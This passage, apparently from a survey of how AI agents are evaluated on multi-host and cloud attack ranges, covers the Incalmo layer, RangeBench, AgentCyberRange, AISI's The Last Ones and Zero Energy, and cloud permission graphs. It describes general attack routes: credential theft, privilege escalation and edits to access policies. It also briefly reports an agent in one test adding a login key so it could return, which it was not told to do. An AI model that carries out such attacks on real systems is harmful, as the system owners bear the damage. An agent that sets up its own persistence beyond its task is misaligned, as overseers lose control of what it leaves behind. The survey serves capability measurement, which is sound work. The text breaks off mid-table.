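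They then compared Sonnet 4 with and without Incalmo on an enlarged set of 40 networks. With Incalmo, the model succeeded at least once on 37 networks and in all five runs on 28. From the command line, it succeeded at least once on 3. When the five runs on each network were pooled, the model with Incalmo took at least half the targets in 21 networks, while the command-line agent took no more than 24% in any network. The successful attacks lasted between 12 and 54 minutes and cost no more than $15 in model fees.

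### Why the command line was so hard

Singer and colleagues compared the command-line agents' logs with their reference solutions. Depending on the model and network, between 47% and 90% of the best system's commands were irrelevant to the attack, such as password guesses or attacks on services that had no weakness. Even when the system chose a useful step, it often got the commands wrong.

An error of that kind also prevents the test from measuring the agent's ability at later steps. If an agent bungles the attack on the example network's website, we can't tell whether it could have used the password.

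Agents that got onto a host often had no stable way to control it, so they repeated the original attack for every command. This became less reliable with each further host. They also filled their memory with command output. In one run of 108 commands, a single command returned more than 30,000 characters of file names. Singer and colleagues think such long records made it harder for the models to keep to a plan.

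These are problems of execution and bookkeeping as well as planning. Incalmo addresses all of them at once, so the difference between 3 and 37 networks doesn't show which problem mattered most.

### Newer models with ordinary tools

By 2026, some models no longer needed Incalmo to finish such attacks. In January, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 could succeed on a minority of its test networks with only standard, open-source tools. The model copied all the simulated personal data out of the Equifax network. botwerks' *claude's getting better at evil* (2026), a page of links with comments, quotes Anthropic's explanation that the model recognised a published weakness at once and wrote a working attack without looking up the weakness or revising the code. In the 2025 experiments, Incalmo's library had supplied that step.

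In April 2026, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues compared two models on eight undefended MHBench networks, and only Claude Opus 4.6 could sustain an attack. The agents that later solved Zero Energy, AISI's hardest range, worked from an ordinary Kali Linux machine. The near-total failure of models at the command line in 2025 therefore does not show a limit on current models.

### Does the layer reveal a capability or supply it?

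One interpretation of the Incalmo results is that the models could already plan an attack on a network, but the command line hid this ability. Another is that Incalmo did the difficult parts, so its authors deserve most of the credit for the score. Depending on the interpretation, a laboratory might treat a success with Incalmo as a warning about the model or as a demonstration of a good attack tool.

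Singer and colleagues tested versions of Incalmo with parts missing on the original ten networks.

| What the model could use | Networks with at least one target taken |
|---|---|
| Command line only | 2, with the best models |
| 19 ready-made low-level moves, the database and the attack-path service | 0, with any of ten models |
| The five high-level actions, without the database and attack-path service | 1 to 5 fewer than with all of Incalmo |
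| All of Incalmo | 6 to 9, depending on the model |

The models had a map of the network and the 19 low-level moves, which included working attacks and came from the same library that the high-level actions use. They still failed everywhere, so Incalmo's benefit can't come only from supplying working attacks. The high-level actions must have helped in some other way, probably by choosing the right attack, running it from the right host and putting several moves in the correct order, which is partly planning. Singer and colleagues don't break down how these runs failed, so it is hard to be more specific.

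Another experiment suggests that the models could do more of the detailed work than their command-line scores implied. Singer and colleagues replaced Incalmo's ordinary software with copies of Claude Sonnet 3.5, each responsible for one kind of action. Sonnet 3.5 failed on all three test networks when it handled every action, but succeeded on all three when it handled only the moves between hosts and ordinary software did the rest. It could evidently make those moves well enough, but could not reliably carry out all the parts of an attack in a row. For moves between hosts, Incalmo seems to have made an existing ability more dependable.

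Other evidence also suggests that Incalmo supplied the capability. Anthropic acknowledges that the researchers built some of Incalmo's tools with these test networks in mind, and that real networks would require new tools. The choice of model also made surprisingly little difference. With Incalmo, small models took at least one target in nine of the ten networks, and on the Equifax network the small Claude Haiku 3.5 copied out every database. If small and large models do about equally well, Incalmo is probably doing most of the difficult work.

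None of these tests removed the language model altogether. A useful comparison would be a simple script that uses the same five actions without judgement, scanning from each host it controls, moving to every host it can and copying out whatever it finds. If the script took targets in nine of ten networks, Incalmo's success would be weak evidence of planning by the models. The script might even have an advantage in the three networks of the larger set where Incalmo failed, because those required a second scan from inside the network, and the models did not seem to account for how a scan's results could depend on where it was run.

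NetSecGame includes a random baseline. Random moves won 6% of games, while ReAct won 95% using the same kinds of moves, so good choices clearly mattered. But the network was smaller and the attacks were simulated. In CybORG, Shaikh and colleagues found that language models of up to 70 billion parameters could not sustain a long attack on their own against active defenders. The attacks went better when the language model set only the general direction and a separate controller, trained in the simulator, picked the moves. As with Incalmo, crediting the combined result to the language model alone would be misleading.

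From this evidence, I think Incalmo supplied the exploits and much of the route-finding, and also let the models use some planning ability they already had. It is still unclear how much planning they did without the script.

For estimating risk, it may not matter much whether a success is due to the model or the layer, because an attacker can build a similar layer or use the one Singer and colleagues have published. A test with the layer shows what someone with good tools could do with the model, at least on networks those tools cover, while a command-line test shows what someone without them could do.

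A layer can also limit a capable model. On the example network, privilege escalation depends on one misconfigured permission. If the software does not detect it, the high-level action fails, and the agent has no other way to become an administrator. An agent with a command line could inspect the permissions itself. This limit will probably matter more as models get better at using ordinary tools. An evaluator who offers high-level actions should therefore also give the agent a command line, and record which it used at each step.

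## Results as networks grow to enterprise size

A larger network can have a longer attack path or more background hosts around it. A designer could give the example network a fourth subnet that the agent has to cross, or leave the path unchanged and add forty office machines. Most tests on larger networks differ in both respects and in many others, so it's hard to tell from a low score what made the task difficult. The largest networks below have about 50 hosts, so "enterprise size" overstates their scale.

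Jiang and colleagues used RangeFactory to build RangeBench, a set of 1,148 ranges. It separates the two kinds of growth because each of its 287 attack chains appears in four networks that differ only in their background. Every chain consists of three compromises, which the verifier checks in order, so each run also gives results for paths of one and two compromises.

### Longer paths

Jiang and colleagues ran four models once on every range, with a limit of 300 turns and one hour. In the main test they used level 2, so the agents knew the topology, the published weakness on each target and any credentials they would need. Kimi K3, an open-weight model from Moonshot AI, did best. It completed the first compromise in 73.8% of runs, the first two in 64.2% and all three in 55.7%. Its success rate at each further hop was therefore

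64.2 / 73.8 = 87.0% and 55.7 / 64.2 = 86.8%

The middle figures for the other models below follow from their average path progress.

| Model | First compromise | Second, after the first | Third, after the second | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 73.8% | 87% | 87% | 55.7% |
| GLM-5.2 | 62.8% | 79% | 83% | 41.2% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 57.8% | 77% | 81% | 36.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44.3% | 70% | 76% | 23.5% |

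Every model did worse at the first host than at either of the later hosts. One likely reason is that models that refuse the task or give up early fail at the first host, so the runs that reach the later hosts are mostly ones in which the model was trying.

If Kimi K3 kept succeeding at 87% of hops, its success rate on a path of n compromises would be

0.738 × 0.87^(n − 1)

which is 21% for ten compromises and 5% for twenty. This assumes that the tenth compromise is no harder than the second, and that the agent can keep track of a much longer attack. It also assumes a bigger budget, because Kimi K3's median run on three hosts already took 44.6 minutes of the permitted hour. There is a bias in the other direction too. Runs that survive many hops come increasingly from ranges that suit the model, so the rate per hop could rise with depth, as it does slightly for the other three models.

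Jiang and colleagues point out that their design can't separate the effect of harder exploits from the difficulty of sustaining a long attack. To separate them, an evaluator would have to start some runs with the earlier hosts already compromised.

### Less starting information

The 87% figure also depends heavily on what the agents knew at the start.

| End-to-end success | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek V4-Pro | GPT-5.6 Luna |
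|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 0: entry address and goal | 15.4% | 10.8% | 8.1% | 4.5% |
| Level 1: also the topology | 20.1% | 14.9% | 11.7% | 6.6% |
| Level 2: also services, weaknesses and credentials | 55.7% | 41.2% | 36.2% | 23.5% |

A map of the network added only a few points to the success rate. The list of weaknesses and credentials roughly tripled the rate and helped the weakest model most in relative terms.

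Jiang and colleagues also published a collection of Kimi K3's runs at all three levels, which shows where the uninformed runs failed. At level 0, the model got through the entrance in 46% of runs and finished in 15%, so about a third of the runs that got in reached the end, compared with about three quarters at level 2. The level 0 figures imply a success rate of 57% for each further hop. Extrapolating from that rate gives a 0.3% chance of completing a path of ten compromises, instead of 21%.

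Most of the difference probably comes from having to search again from each new host. The one-hour limit may also contribute, since an agent that spends half of it looking for the first weakness has less time for the other two.

### More background hosts

Each network has four versions that differ in size but keep the same path, so comparing them shows the effect of size. Jiang and colleagues report these results at level 2.

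| Visible nodes | About 7 | About 12 | About 31 | About 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3, success | 60.8% | 57.3% | 53.9% | 50.2% |
| Kimi K3, median tool calls | 104 | 125 | 151 | 177 |
| Kimi K3, median minutes | 33.2 | 40.1 | 48.4 | 56.7 |
| GLM-5.2, success | 46.1% | 42.8% | 39.4% | 36.0% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro, success | 40.9% | 37.6% | 34.1% | 30.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, success | 29.0% | 25.8% | 22.5% | 19.2% |

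In a network seven times as large, Kimi K3 made 70% more tool calls, and its success rate fell by about ten percentage points. The other models' success rates fell by about as much, which for GPT-5.6 Luna meant a third fewer successes.

Kimi K3 made about 1.7 more tool calls for each node added, which is surprising because at level 2 the agent already knows which hosts to attack and could ignore the rest. The experiment therefore measures how much background hosts distract an agent that doesn't need them. Adding hosts might lower the success rate more at level 0, where the agent has to search them, although that rate is only 15% and can't fall as far.

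Part of the loss may be due to the time limit. In the largest networks the median run took 60.0 minutes with GLM-5.2 and 63.7 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. These times include some overhead that didn't count towards the limit, but many of the runs must have ended at or near it. Time can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-5.6 Luna lost almost as many points with a median run of only 35 minutes.

The exact figures call for some caution. Each enlargement lowered every model's rate by 3.2 to 3.7 percentage points, although the first added about 5 nodes and the other two about 19 each. With 287 runs per size, chance alone should have made these drops vary by a point or more. Several of the rates, including Kimi K3's 60.8%, also don't correspond to a whole number of runs out of 287. GPT-5.6 Luna's four rates average 24.1%, but its overall rate is 23.5%. The table may be based on a slightly different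 set of runs or on an adjustment that the paper doesn't describe.

Jiang and colleagues' error bounds are wide. For Kimi K3, the effect of going from the smallest to the largest network lies between a loss of 26.6 points and a gain of 5.4. Their method makes almost no assumptions about the data, whereas a standard approximation gives a margin of about 8 points instead of 16. With that smaller margin, the loss would be real but imprecisely measured.

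### Eight hand-built ranges

RangeBench's chains all have the same shape, and its agents mostly exploit published weaknesses. The eight ranges in AgentCyberRange are more varied. Liu and colleagues divide each range into three to seven networks, and the agents have to find credentials, tunnel through hosts they have taken over and search code repositories. Some hosts restart periodically, so an agent loses access to them unless it has set up a way back in. Some ranges also have defences.

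Six systems, each a model running in a coding agent, made three attempts at each range. They had 500 steps, two hours, and a standard set of attack tools with short instructions. The best system, GPT-5.5 in Codex, took an average of 31.7% of the targets when it started with only the entry addresses.

That percentage excludes most of the 156 hosts. Liu and colleagues list 43 hosts on attack chains, but a score of 31.71% is impossible with 43 targets, because 13 of 43 is 30.2% and 14 of 43 is 32.6%. The score matches 13 of 41, and the other systems' first-attempt scores also correspond to whole numbers of hosts out of 41, so two of the listed hosts seem not to have counted. The two-host difference hardly affects the result, but multiplying the percentage by 156 would give about 49 hosts taken by GPT-5.5, when it took about 13.

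In three attempts, GPT-5.5 captured 18 of the 41 targets at least once, an average of 2.2 times each, and never captured the other 23. If all the targets had been equally hard and the attempts independent, its 39 captures would have covered about 28 targets (68%). More attempts of the same kind would probably add few targets.

Success also varied greatly between ranges, with the best agents taking over nearly the whole network in some and getting no further than the entry point in others. The ranges all have between 15 and 23 hosts, so size can't explain much of the difference.

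The time limit may also have affected the ranking. GPT-5.5's runs averaged 85 minutes, GLM-5.1's 111 and Kimi 2.6's 104. Many of the GLM-5.1 and Kimi 2.6 runs must have come close to the two-hour limit, and a faster connection to those models might have raised their scores.

### How agents failed inside the networks

In a run on one range with 21 hosts, GPT-5.5 tried several unproductive services before it broke into a reporting application, and then gained full rights through a database on the same machine. In that database it found an administrator's login for a website in the second network. It tunnelled through to the website, took over the server through a file-upload flaw, and used a stored key to gain full rights there. From that server it reached a third network and exploited a flaw that let it read files. The last host required a password that the agent was supposed to recover from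 the previous machine, but it never found the password and got no further.

Liu and colleagues saw the same weakness elsewhere, such as when agents took over the company wiki but did not search it properly. To test whether specialised software would help, the researchers ran PentestGPT-V2, an agent built for security testing, on the ranges on which all six systems had failed. It had the same tools, prompt and budget, and it also failed to look for credentials systematically.

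Chance also affected the results. In one attempt, GPT-5.5 attacked a message service with a ready-made exploit and failed, but in another it wrote its own exploit for the same service and took control of the host.

GPT-5.5's average rose to 46.3%, or 19 of 41 targets, when it had a list of known weaknesses. This gain was much smaller than that of the informed agents in RangeBench. Knowing the weaknesses probably helps less when a path depends on finding a password in a particular file.

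### The Last Ones

AISI's corporate range, The Last Ones, has fewer hosts than the largest RangeBench networks but a much longer attack path. It has about 20 hosts in four subnets, and the attack takes 32 steps, from mapping the network to taking it over completely. AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours. The agent starts with access to the network and may use up to 100 million tokens.

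In April 2026, AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish. Several others have finished since. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gave updated results in May, and UK AISI / CAISI (2026), a joint assessment with the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, added Kimi K3 in July.

| Model | Complete runs | Average steps |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 | 16 |
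| Claude Mythos Preview, April | 3 of 10 | 22 |
| GPT-5.5 | 2 of 10, later 3 of 10 | – |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | – |
| GLM-5.2 | None reported | 11 |
| Kimi K3 | 1 of 10 | 17 |
| Leading US models in July | Up to 7 of 10 | 28.5 |

Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) gives AISI's first count for GPT-5.5 as 2 of 10, and AISI reported 3 of 10 a few weeks later. AISI's later post attributes Mythos Preview's improvement to a newer checkpoint, a version saved later in training, but gives no reason for the change in GPT-5.5's count. A caption in The Decoder calls the model in AISI's updated chart "GPT-5.5-Cyber", so AISI may have tested a different version. The difference could also be due to chance. A model that finishes a quarter of the time would score 2 of 10 in 28% of ten-run sets and 3 of 10 in 25%, so the two counts are not evidence of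 an improvement.

The step counts are a rough check on whether agents have a constant success rate per hop. If an agent had the same chance at each of the 32 steps, a 30% completion rate would imply an average of about 18 steps, and a 10% rate about 12. Mythos Preview averaged 22 and Kimi K3 averaged 17. Ten runs are too few to rule out luck, but agents may be getting through most steps easily and getting stuck on a few hard ones. GLM-5.2's runs seem to fit this pattern. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, it kept pace with Claude Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. AISI can't tell from this whether the model lacked the skill for that step or had lost track of the attack.

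A full-length run cost AISI about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could therefore make about 70 DeepSeek runs for the price of one Opus run. One of those runs might well succeed if the model's failures are random, but repetition achieves little if the model always gets stuck at the same step.

### From The Last Ones to Zero Energy

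AISI made its next ranges harder mainly by adding security. It spent five months building Zero Energy, which is still a small network, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

GPT-6.2 Astra solved the simulation in all 12 runs, the fastest in 5 hours and 18 minutes. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6 Astra solved it in all 11 completed runs and that an infrastructure fault ended the twelfth. GPT-6 Astra was much slower than its successor, with a median of 42.6 hours and $429 per solution, according to Help Net Security.

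GPT-5.6 Sol never solved Zero Energy, but the next generation of models solved it routinely. Complete success and complete failure rank the models but show little about how far apart they are. Time and cost still distinguish the two Astra models, but not the models that fail. Because Zero Energy has no planted path, AISI has no fixed list of steps for giving failed runs partial credit. The router error gave all the models a better starting position than AISI intended, so a corrected version may be harder. AISI also plans to test other companies' models, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026).

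### Two agents on a defence exercise network

In *AEGIS*, researchers in the Singapore Armed Forces ran two agents on the CIDeX 2025 exercise network, which has 46 hosts. The agents were Cochise, a scaffold for attacking multi-host networks, and OpenHands, a general coding agent. Both used Claude Sonnet 4.5, and each made three runs lasting between 2 and 5.5 hours.

Both agents found hosts, services and possible weaknesses, but neither moved from one host to another. Cochise never got into a host. It concentrated on weaknesses in one web server that would only have revealed information, and it dismissed without testing an exploit that might have worked, because the version numbers didn't match. OpenHands got into a host in every run but lost its connection eight times in total. Each time it repeated the original attack and went on exploring, when it should have set up a more stable connection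 first. It also searched only one internal subnet for further targets.

The researchers conclude that the agents remembered what they had found but lacked a tester's judgement about when to try something, how widely to look and what to prepare for. They based this on comparing the logs with what they thought a skilled person would have done, and used it to justify their own system's design. Infrastructure problems also cut the runs short, so the agents might have got further with more time.

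Network size doesn't seem to be the main reason for the failure, since the same model, with standard tools, completed the Equifax attack in MHBench, whose networks have up to 50 hosts. That attack follows a convenient route through one well-known weakness and stored passwords. The agents found no such route in the exercise network.

### Why the scores do not share a scale

GPT-5.5's similar scores on AgentCyberRange (31.7%) and The Last Ones (30% in AISI's later count) measure different things. The first is the average share of target hosts the model took in eight ranges, and the second is the share of runs in which it took over one network completely.

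| Test | What the score counts | Hosts | Limit per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| RangeBench | Runs that complete three compromises | About 7 to 50 visible | 300 turns, one hour |
| AgentCyberRange | Share of 41 target hosts taken | 15 to 23 | 500 steps, two hours |
| The Last Ones | Complete runs, or steps out of 32 | About 20 | 100 million tokens |
| *AEGIS* experiment | Stages of an attack reached | 46 | Until the infrastructure failed |

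The results wouldn't be comparable even if each were expressed as a share of the attack path completed. A compromise in RangeBench means exploiting a published weakness on one host, whereas The Last Ones divides an attack on about 20 hosts into 32 steps of unequal difficulty. The tests also treat refusals differently, and UK AISI / CAISI switched off the US models' safeguards to reduce refusals.

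A common scale would require results from many models on the same tests. The US centre's method uses item response theory, which statisticians developed for school exams. It estimates each task's difficulty and each model's ability together, from the record of which models solved which tasks. On the centre's scale, a model that scores 400 points higher than another has ten times the odds of solving a given task. But Kimi K3's position on the scale comes only from a separate set of 41 exploit-writing tasks, not from its result on The Last Ones.

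Kimi K3, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro rank in that order on both RangeBench and The Last Ones, which is some evidence that the two tests measure related skills. Kimi K3 leads GLM-5.2 by 14.5 percentage points on RangeBench and by six steps on The Last Ones, but three models are far too few to establish how steps convert to percentage points.

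## Cloud environments

In the networks described so far, an attacker advances by taking over one host after another. Many companies now rent servers, databases and storage from a cloud provider such as Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft Azure or Google Cloud. An attacker who gets into a company's cloud account may reach its data without taking over more hosts. Many ordinary ranges run on rented cloud machines, but there the agent attacks only the machines, not the account that controls them.

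Suppose the imaginary company moves its record from the database server to cloud storage. Cloud storage usually accepts requests from anywhere on the internet, so the three subnets no longer protect the record. Access now depends on which identity sends the request and what that identity is allowed to do. Attackers first got in through identities and permissions in more than 70% of cloud attacks, according to Google Cloud's threat report for the first half of 2026, as cited in Expert Insights' *Agentic AI Red Team Takes Control of AWS in Seconds*.

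### Principals, roles, policies and the control plane

A principal is any identity that can send requests to the provider, such as an employee's account or a program's account. A policy is a document that states which actions a principal may take on which resources, and sometimes under what conditions. In AWS, a role is an identity with no permanent password that other principals can take on temporarily if the policies allow it. In Azure and Google Cloud, a role is a named set of permissions that an administrator grants to a principal. The examples below use the AWS meaning.

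The control plane is the provider's interface for creating, changing and deleting resources and for editing policies. The data plane handles access to the contents of resources, such as reading a stored file. A control-plane request can change who may read that file.

Palo Alto Networks, a security company, argues that this arrangement suits language-model agents. Every action is a structured request that a program can send, built-in functions list the account's contents, and an agent with valid credentials looks like a legitimate user. Agents should also avoid a problem that held them back in MHBench and on the CIDeX network, where they kept losing connections to hosts they had compromised.

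A cloud account can change during a run. Providers add machines when traffic rises and remove them afterwards, and credentials expire. In AWS, the credentials for a role last one hour by default. An agent that worked for 15.4 hours, the median for GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy, would have to renew them 15 times. Skandylas and Asplund's method for placing goals assumes that the attacker never loses a capability, so it would need changes before it could guarantee that a cloud range is solvable.

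### A five-node permission graph

A designer can specify a cloud range as a graph whose nodes are principals and resources. Each edge is a permission a principal has over another node. The graph resembles an attack graph, except that the attacker moves between identities instead of hosts.

For example, a cloud account might have three roles and two data stores. The agent starts with the web role, which the company's website uses, and has to read the data store that holds the records.

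| Principal | Permission | Target | On a path to the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web role | Take on | Deployment role | Yes |
| Deployment role | Take on | Data role | Yes |
| Data role | Read | Record store | Yes |
| Web role | Write to | Log store | No |
| Deployment role | Read | Log store | No |
| Data role | Read | Log store | No |
| Data role | Take on | Web role | No |

Three of the seven permissions are on the path, and the other four are background. The log store doesn't lead to anything else, and the agent already has the web role by the time it can use the last permission.

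If the designer ignores the different kinds of permission, each of the three roles can have an edge to any of the four other nodes, which makes 12 possible edges. The intended path needs three of them. Another three would create shortcuts: from the web role to the data role, from the web role to the record store, and from the deployment role to the record store. Each of the remaining six can be present or absent, so 2⁶ = 64 graphs have this path and no shorter one.

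The kind of permission matters too. A deployment role that may only write to the record store does not let the agent read the record, but one that may change the store's access policy lets the agent grant itself permission to read. Adding the policy permission brings the total to eight permissions, four of them on a path to the goal, and cuts the shortest path from three steps to two.

### Generating different accounts

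A generator could start from this path and add background roles and stores. As with background hosts, these add to the agent's search only if the agent can reach them early enough, so roles that it can take on only after it has the data role add nothing.

An agent that can read the policies may not need to try roles one by one. *TAC* (2023), a program that looks for ways to gain more rights in AWS accounts, distinguishes between full and partial views of the permissions. A range designer could use the same distinction to set difficulty, by choosing whether the agent can list every policy and work out the route in advance or has to learn it from which requests succeed.

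A range generator can also vary the class of mistake that opens the attack path. *Evaluating Behavioral Context for Interpretable IAM Policy Risk Scoring in Cloud Environments* (2026) presents 534 observations from controlled runs in a dedicated AWS account, an average of 41 for each of 13 scenario families. Five families involve privilege escalation, for instance by changing a policy or passing a role to a virtual machine. Four involve exposed data, such as stored files, encryption keys and passwords. The last four involve changes to the access rules themselves, and one of these reduces permissions to what the principal needs. The dataset is meant for rating the risk of policies and includes no attacks by agents, but a generator could choose mistakes from its families. The family that reduces permissions would help it produce accounts in which a familiar-looking path is closed.

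After choosing a graph, the generator has to write policies that produce it. This is difficult because several policies can apply to one request, and a rule that denies the request overrides one that allows it. On the five-node graph, the designer should test all 12 edges in the running account to confirm that the seven intended permissions work and the other five fail.

Even this test misses routes that the agent creates. Suppose the web role cannot take on the deployment role but may edit the policy that controls who can. A graph of only the current rights to take on roles and read data has no path to the record, but the agent can create one with a single change. Skyhawk, a security vendor, reported a similar case from a test on an unnamed client. According to Expert Insights, a fixed attack graph showed no route from low privileges to control of the whole organisation, but Skyhawk's AI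 system found one by changing roles as it went. Nobody has independently verified the account.

The designer therefore has to include permissions to change policies and work out what each change would make possible. *CloudLens* (2024) describes identities, permissions and resources as a list of relations in a text file, in a format general enough for AWS, Azure and Google Cloud. Its program builds attack graphs from such lists and detected a range of attacks in 14 real cloud instances. The paper also proves that the attack problem is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case quickly. A designer can search five nodes exhaustively, but in an account with thousands of permissions it may be more practical to limit which policies the agent can change.

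### Real accounts, emulators and ready-made scenarios

A cloud range can run in a real cloud account or in a local emulator, a program that imitates the provider's interface on the evaluator's own machine. Collections such as CloudGoat, from the security company Rhino Security Labs, supply deliberately vulnerable scenarios, which save the evaluator from designing a range but must still be deployed in a real AWS account.

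| | Disposable real account | Local emulator | Ready-made scenarios in a real account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Realism | The provider's actual services and permission checks | Depends on which services and checks the emulator copies | Real services, but usually small accounts with one intended route |
| Cost | Charges for machines, databases and storage, which grow with repeated runs | Mostly the evaluator's own computing time, plus any licence | The same charges, but little design work |
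| Cleanup | Delete everything, including what the agent created, or close the account | Restart from a clean copy | The collection's tools remove what they deployed |
| Provider's rules | Apply | Do not apply if no request leaves the machine | Apply |

The large providers generally let customers test their own resources, but they forbid denial-of-service attacks and attacks on other customers. Some services have further restrictions, so the evaluator has to check the current rules before each series of tests. An agent with a full command line may send a request that the designers did not expect.

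An emulator avoids this risk, but a permission test is meaningless unless the emulator enforces permissions. LocalStack, a widely used AWS emulator, does not enforce them by default, so on the five-node graph the agent could read the record with its first request. More subtly, an emulator that checks permissions slightly differently from the provider can open a route that would fail in a real account or block one that would work.

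CloudGoat's scenarios and their solutions are public, so a model may already know them, but they are still useful for checking that a scaffold works.

AWS has built much of what is needed to test agents in real accounts. In July 2026 it released a research preview of aws-bench, which measures how well agents investigate problems, fix them and set up infrastructure. Each test case consists of a request in plain English, a defined set of cloud resources and a correct answer, according to AWS (2026). InfoQ (2026) reports that the benchmark deploys the resources from code into isolated, disposable accounts. The agent works from a sandboxed container with limited credentials, and either a program or a language model scores the result.

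These tasks do not include attacks, but a cloud range could use the same arrangement with a planted weakness and a secret token for a program to check. Disposable accounts are especially useful for attacks because agents create their own resources. In a test by Palo Alto Networks, an agent created new storage and, without being told to, added a login key to a machine so that it could return. Deleting only the resources listed in the deployment code would have left the storage behind for the next run.

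A real account also needs a connection to the provider, so the evaluator cannot cut the range off from the internet. The accidental break-ins that Anthropic found are a reason to allow connections only to the addresses the range needs.

### Joining an office network to a cloud account

Many companies have both an office network and a cloud account, and an attack can cross between them in either direction. An attacker who controls a host may find a cloud credential stored on it or, if the host is a rented machine, may be able to use a role that the provider has attached to it for its programs. In the other direction, a principal with enough rights can often run commands on a rented machine through the control plane, without logging in to the machine.

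A designer can represent this by combining the two graphs into one that has both kinds of edge. Suppose the backup server in the example network sends a nightly copy of the database to cloud storage. The website keeps its pictures in the same storage, and an administrator has given the web server's role permission to read everything there. After taking over the web server, the agent can read the record from the copy, which shortens the attack path from three compromises to one. The agent never connects to the application server or the database server, so a test of the firewall rules would find nothing wrong, and only a search of the combined graph would reveal the shorter path.

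The GPT-5.5 system card describes 15 scenarios that OpenAI runs internally on emulated networks, including two of this mixed kind. In "Azure SSRF", the agent exploits a web application, steals valid credentials and changes access policies to move further. (SSRF, or server-side request forgery, is a type of flaw that lets a visitor make a server send requests on their behalf.) In "Financial Capital", the agent changes a company directory, reuses valid accounts and uses credentials found in cloud storage.

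GPT-5.3-Codex, GPT-5.4 Thinking and GPT-5.5 all passed both cloud scenarios. They passed 12, 11 and 14 of the 15 scenarios overall, respectively, so the cloud scenarios were among the easier ones and do not distinguish between the three models.

A model passes a scenario if it succeeds at least once in 16 attempts, so even a model that succeeds 5% of the time has a 56% chance of passing. The results therefore show that these models can complete such attacks, but their success rates could be anywhere from very low to nearly perfect. OpenAI describes each scenario in a sentence or two and does not say how many permissions the agent had to search or whether the Azure scenario used Azure itself or an imitation.

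### How well agents do in cloud accounts

Wiz, which sells cloud security, tested 25 combinations of models and coding agents on 257 challenges in five categories. The models included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2. According to Wiz's *Introducing AI Cyber Model Arena*, the cloud challenges involve multi-step attacks on misconfigured environments in AWS, Azure, Google Cloud and Kubernetes, a system for running containers across many machines. The agents worked in network-isolated containers with the providers' command-line tools and had no time limit. They had to retrieve a flag, and Wiz counted the best of three attempts.

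Wiz's results summary, *The AI Offensive Security Benchmark*, describes cloud exploitation as "still out of reach" but gives no cloud scores to support this. The same sentence reports that 13 of the 25 combinations scored zero, but that figure is for finding previously unknown weaknesses in software. The cloud category can't be very large, because 176 of the 257 challenges involve detecting known vulnerabilities in code, and cloud shares the remaining 81 with three other categories. Across the whole benchmark, the same model's score could vary by more than 40 percentage points depending on the agent software around it, so a failure in the cloud category may not be due to the model alone.

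Palo Alto Networks, by contrast, concludes that AI-driven cloud attacks have "reached functional maturity". Its system, Zealot, has a supervising agent that directs three specialist agents, one each for networks, web applications and cloud services. The supervisor keeps a shared record of the hosts, credentials and cloud resources found so far, much as Incalmo keeps a database. The researchers placed Zealot on a machine in a Google Cloud sandbox with planted weaknesses and told it to copy sensitive data out of BigQuery, Google's data warehouse. It succeeded by exploiting a flaw in a web application and overly broad permissions, one of which it changed itself.

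This is a demonstration in one environment, and it tested only weaknesses that Palo Alto Networks staff had planted. The company does not name the models or report how many runs it made and how many succeeded. People had to step in when agents got stuck, for example when one spent a long time examining an irrelevant address. The company also has a commercial interest in the conclusion because it sells products that defend against such attacks.

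Scoring differences may partly explain the contrast with Wiz. An agent with a 10% success rate per attempt would pass a challenge 27% of the time under Wiz's rule of three attempts and 81% of the time under OpenAI's rule of 16, while a demonstration can continue until an attempt succeeds. The tasks also differ, and without Wiz's cloud scores or Palo Alto Networks' run counts, it is impossible to tell how much the two results disagree.

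AISI used frontier models and coding agents to look for misconfigurations in the cloud infrastructure of its own research systems, and found some within a limited time. The approaches that took more human work gave clearer results. In one, staff built an automated test in Inspect, AISI's evaluation software, and in another, a person worked alongside the model. The exercise is evidence that models can help find real cloud weaknesses, but it doesn't measure what an agent can do without human help.

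The larger evaluations of offensive agents mostly use networks other than cloud environments. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compares seven models on a corporate network and an industrial control system. In July 2026, OpenAI left its table of 15 scenarios out of the system card for GPT-5.6 Sol and reported AISI's results on two simulated corporate networks instead.

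This is thin evidence for a setting where so many companies keep their data. No published result here reports an end-to-end success rate over repeated runs in a cloud account, and none varies the number of background permissions around a fixed path, as RangeBench does with hosts. Evaluators also haven't compared agents that can read every policy with agents that can't. Any such test would need a conventional search program as a baseline, because programs such as *CloudLens* can already find routes through permissions without a language model.

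## Ranges with active defenders

In most of the ranges described so far, nobody responds to the attack. On the example network, an agent can guess passwords for an hour without locking an account. It can scan all seven hosts without raising an alert, and if it takes over the web server, nobody resets the machine. Noisy behaviour uses time and tokens but has no other drawback for the agent.

Researchers at RAND, a US research organisation, argue that such tests have become too easy. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) reused capture-the-flag challenges from an earlier study with human participants. Those participants had almost never solved the harder challenges, even with eight hours and a 2025 chatbot. Claude Code, running Anthropic's Sonnet and Opus 4.6 models, solved each challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total.

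Sperisen and colleagues conclude that evaluations should include defenders who can detect and counter an attack. They also point out that AI may help defenders, an effect that tests of offence alone don't measure. But none of their own tests had a defender, so their results don't show how much difference one would make.

### Four ways to add a defence

| Addition | On the example network | When the evaluator repeats the run |
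|---|---|---|
| Scripted rules | Five failed logins lock an account; a script patches the website after an hour | The same action brings the same response, apart from small differences in timing |
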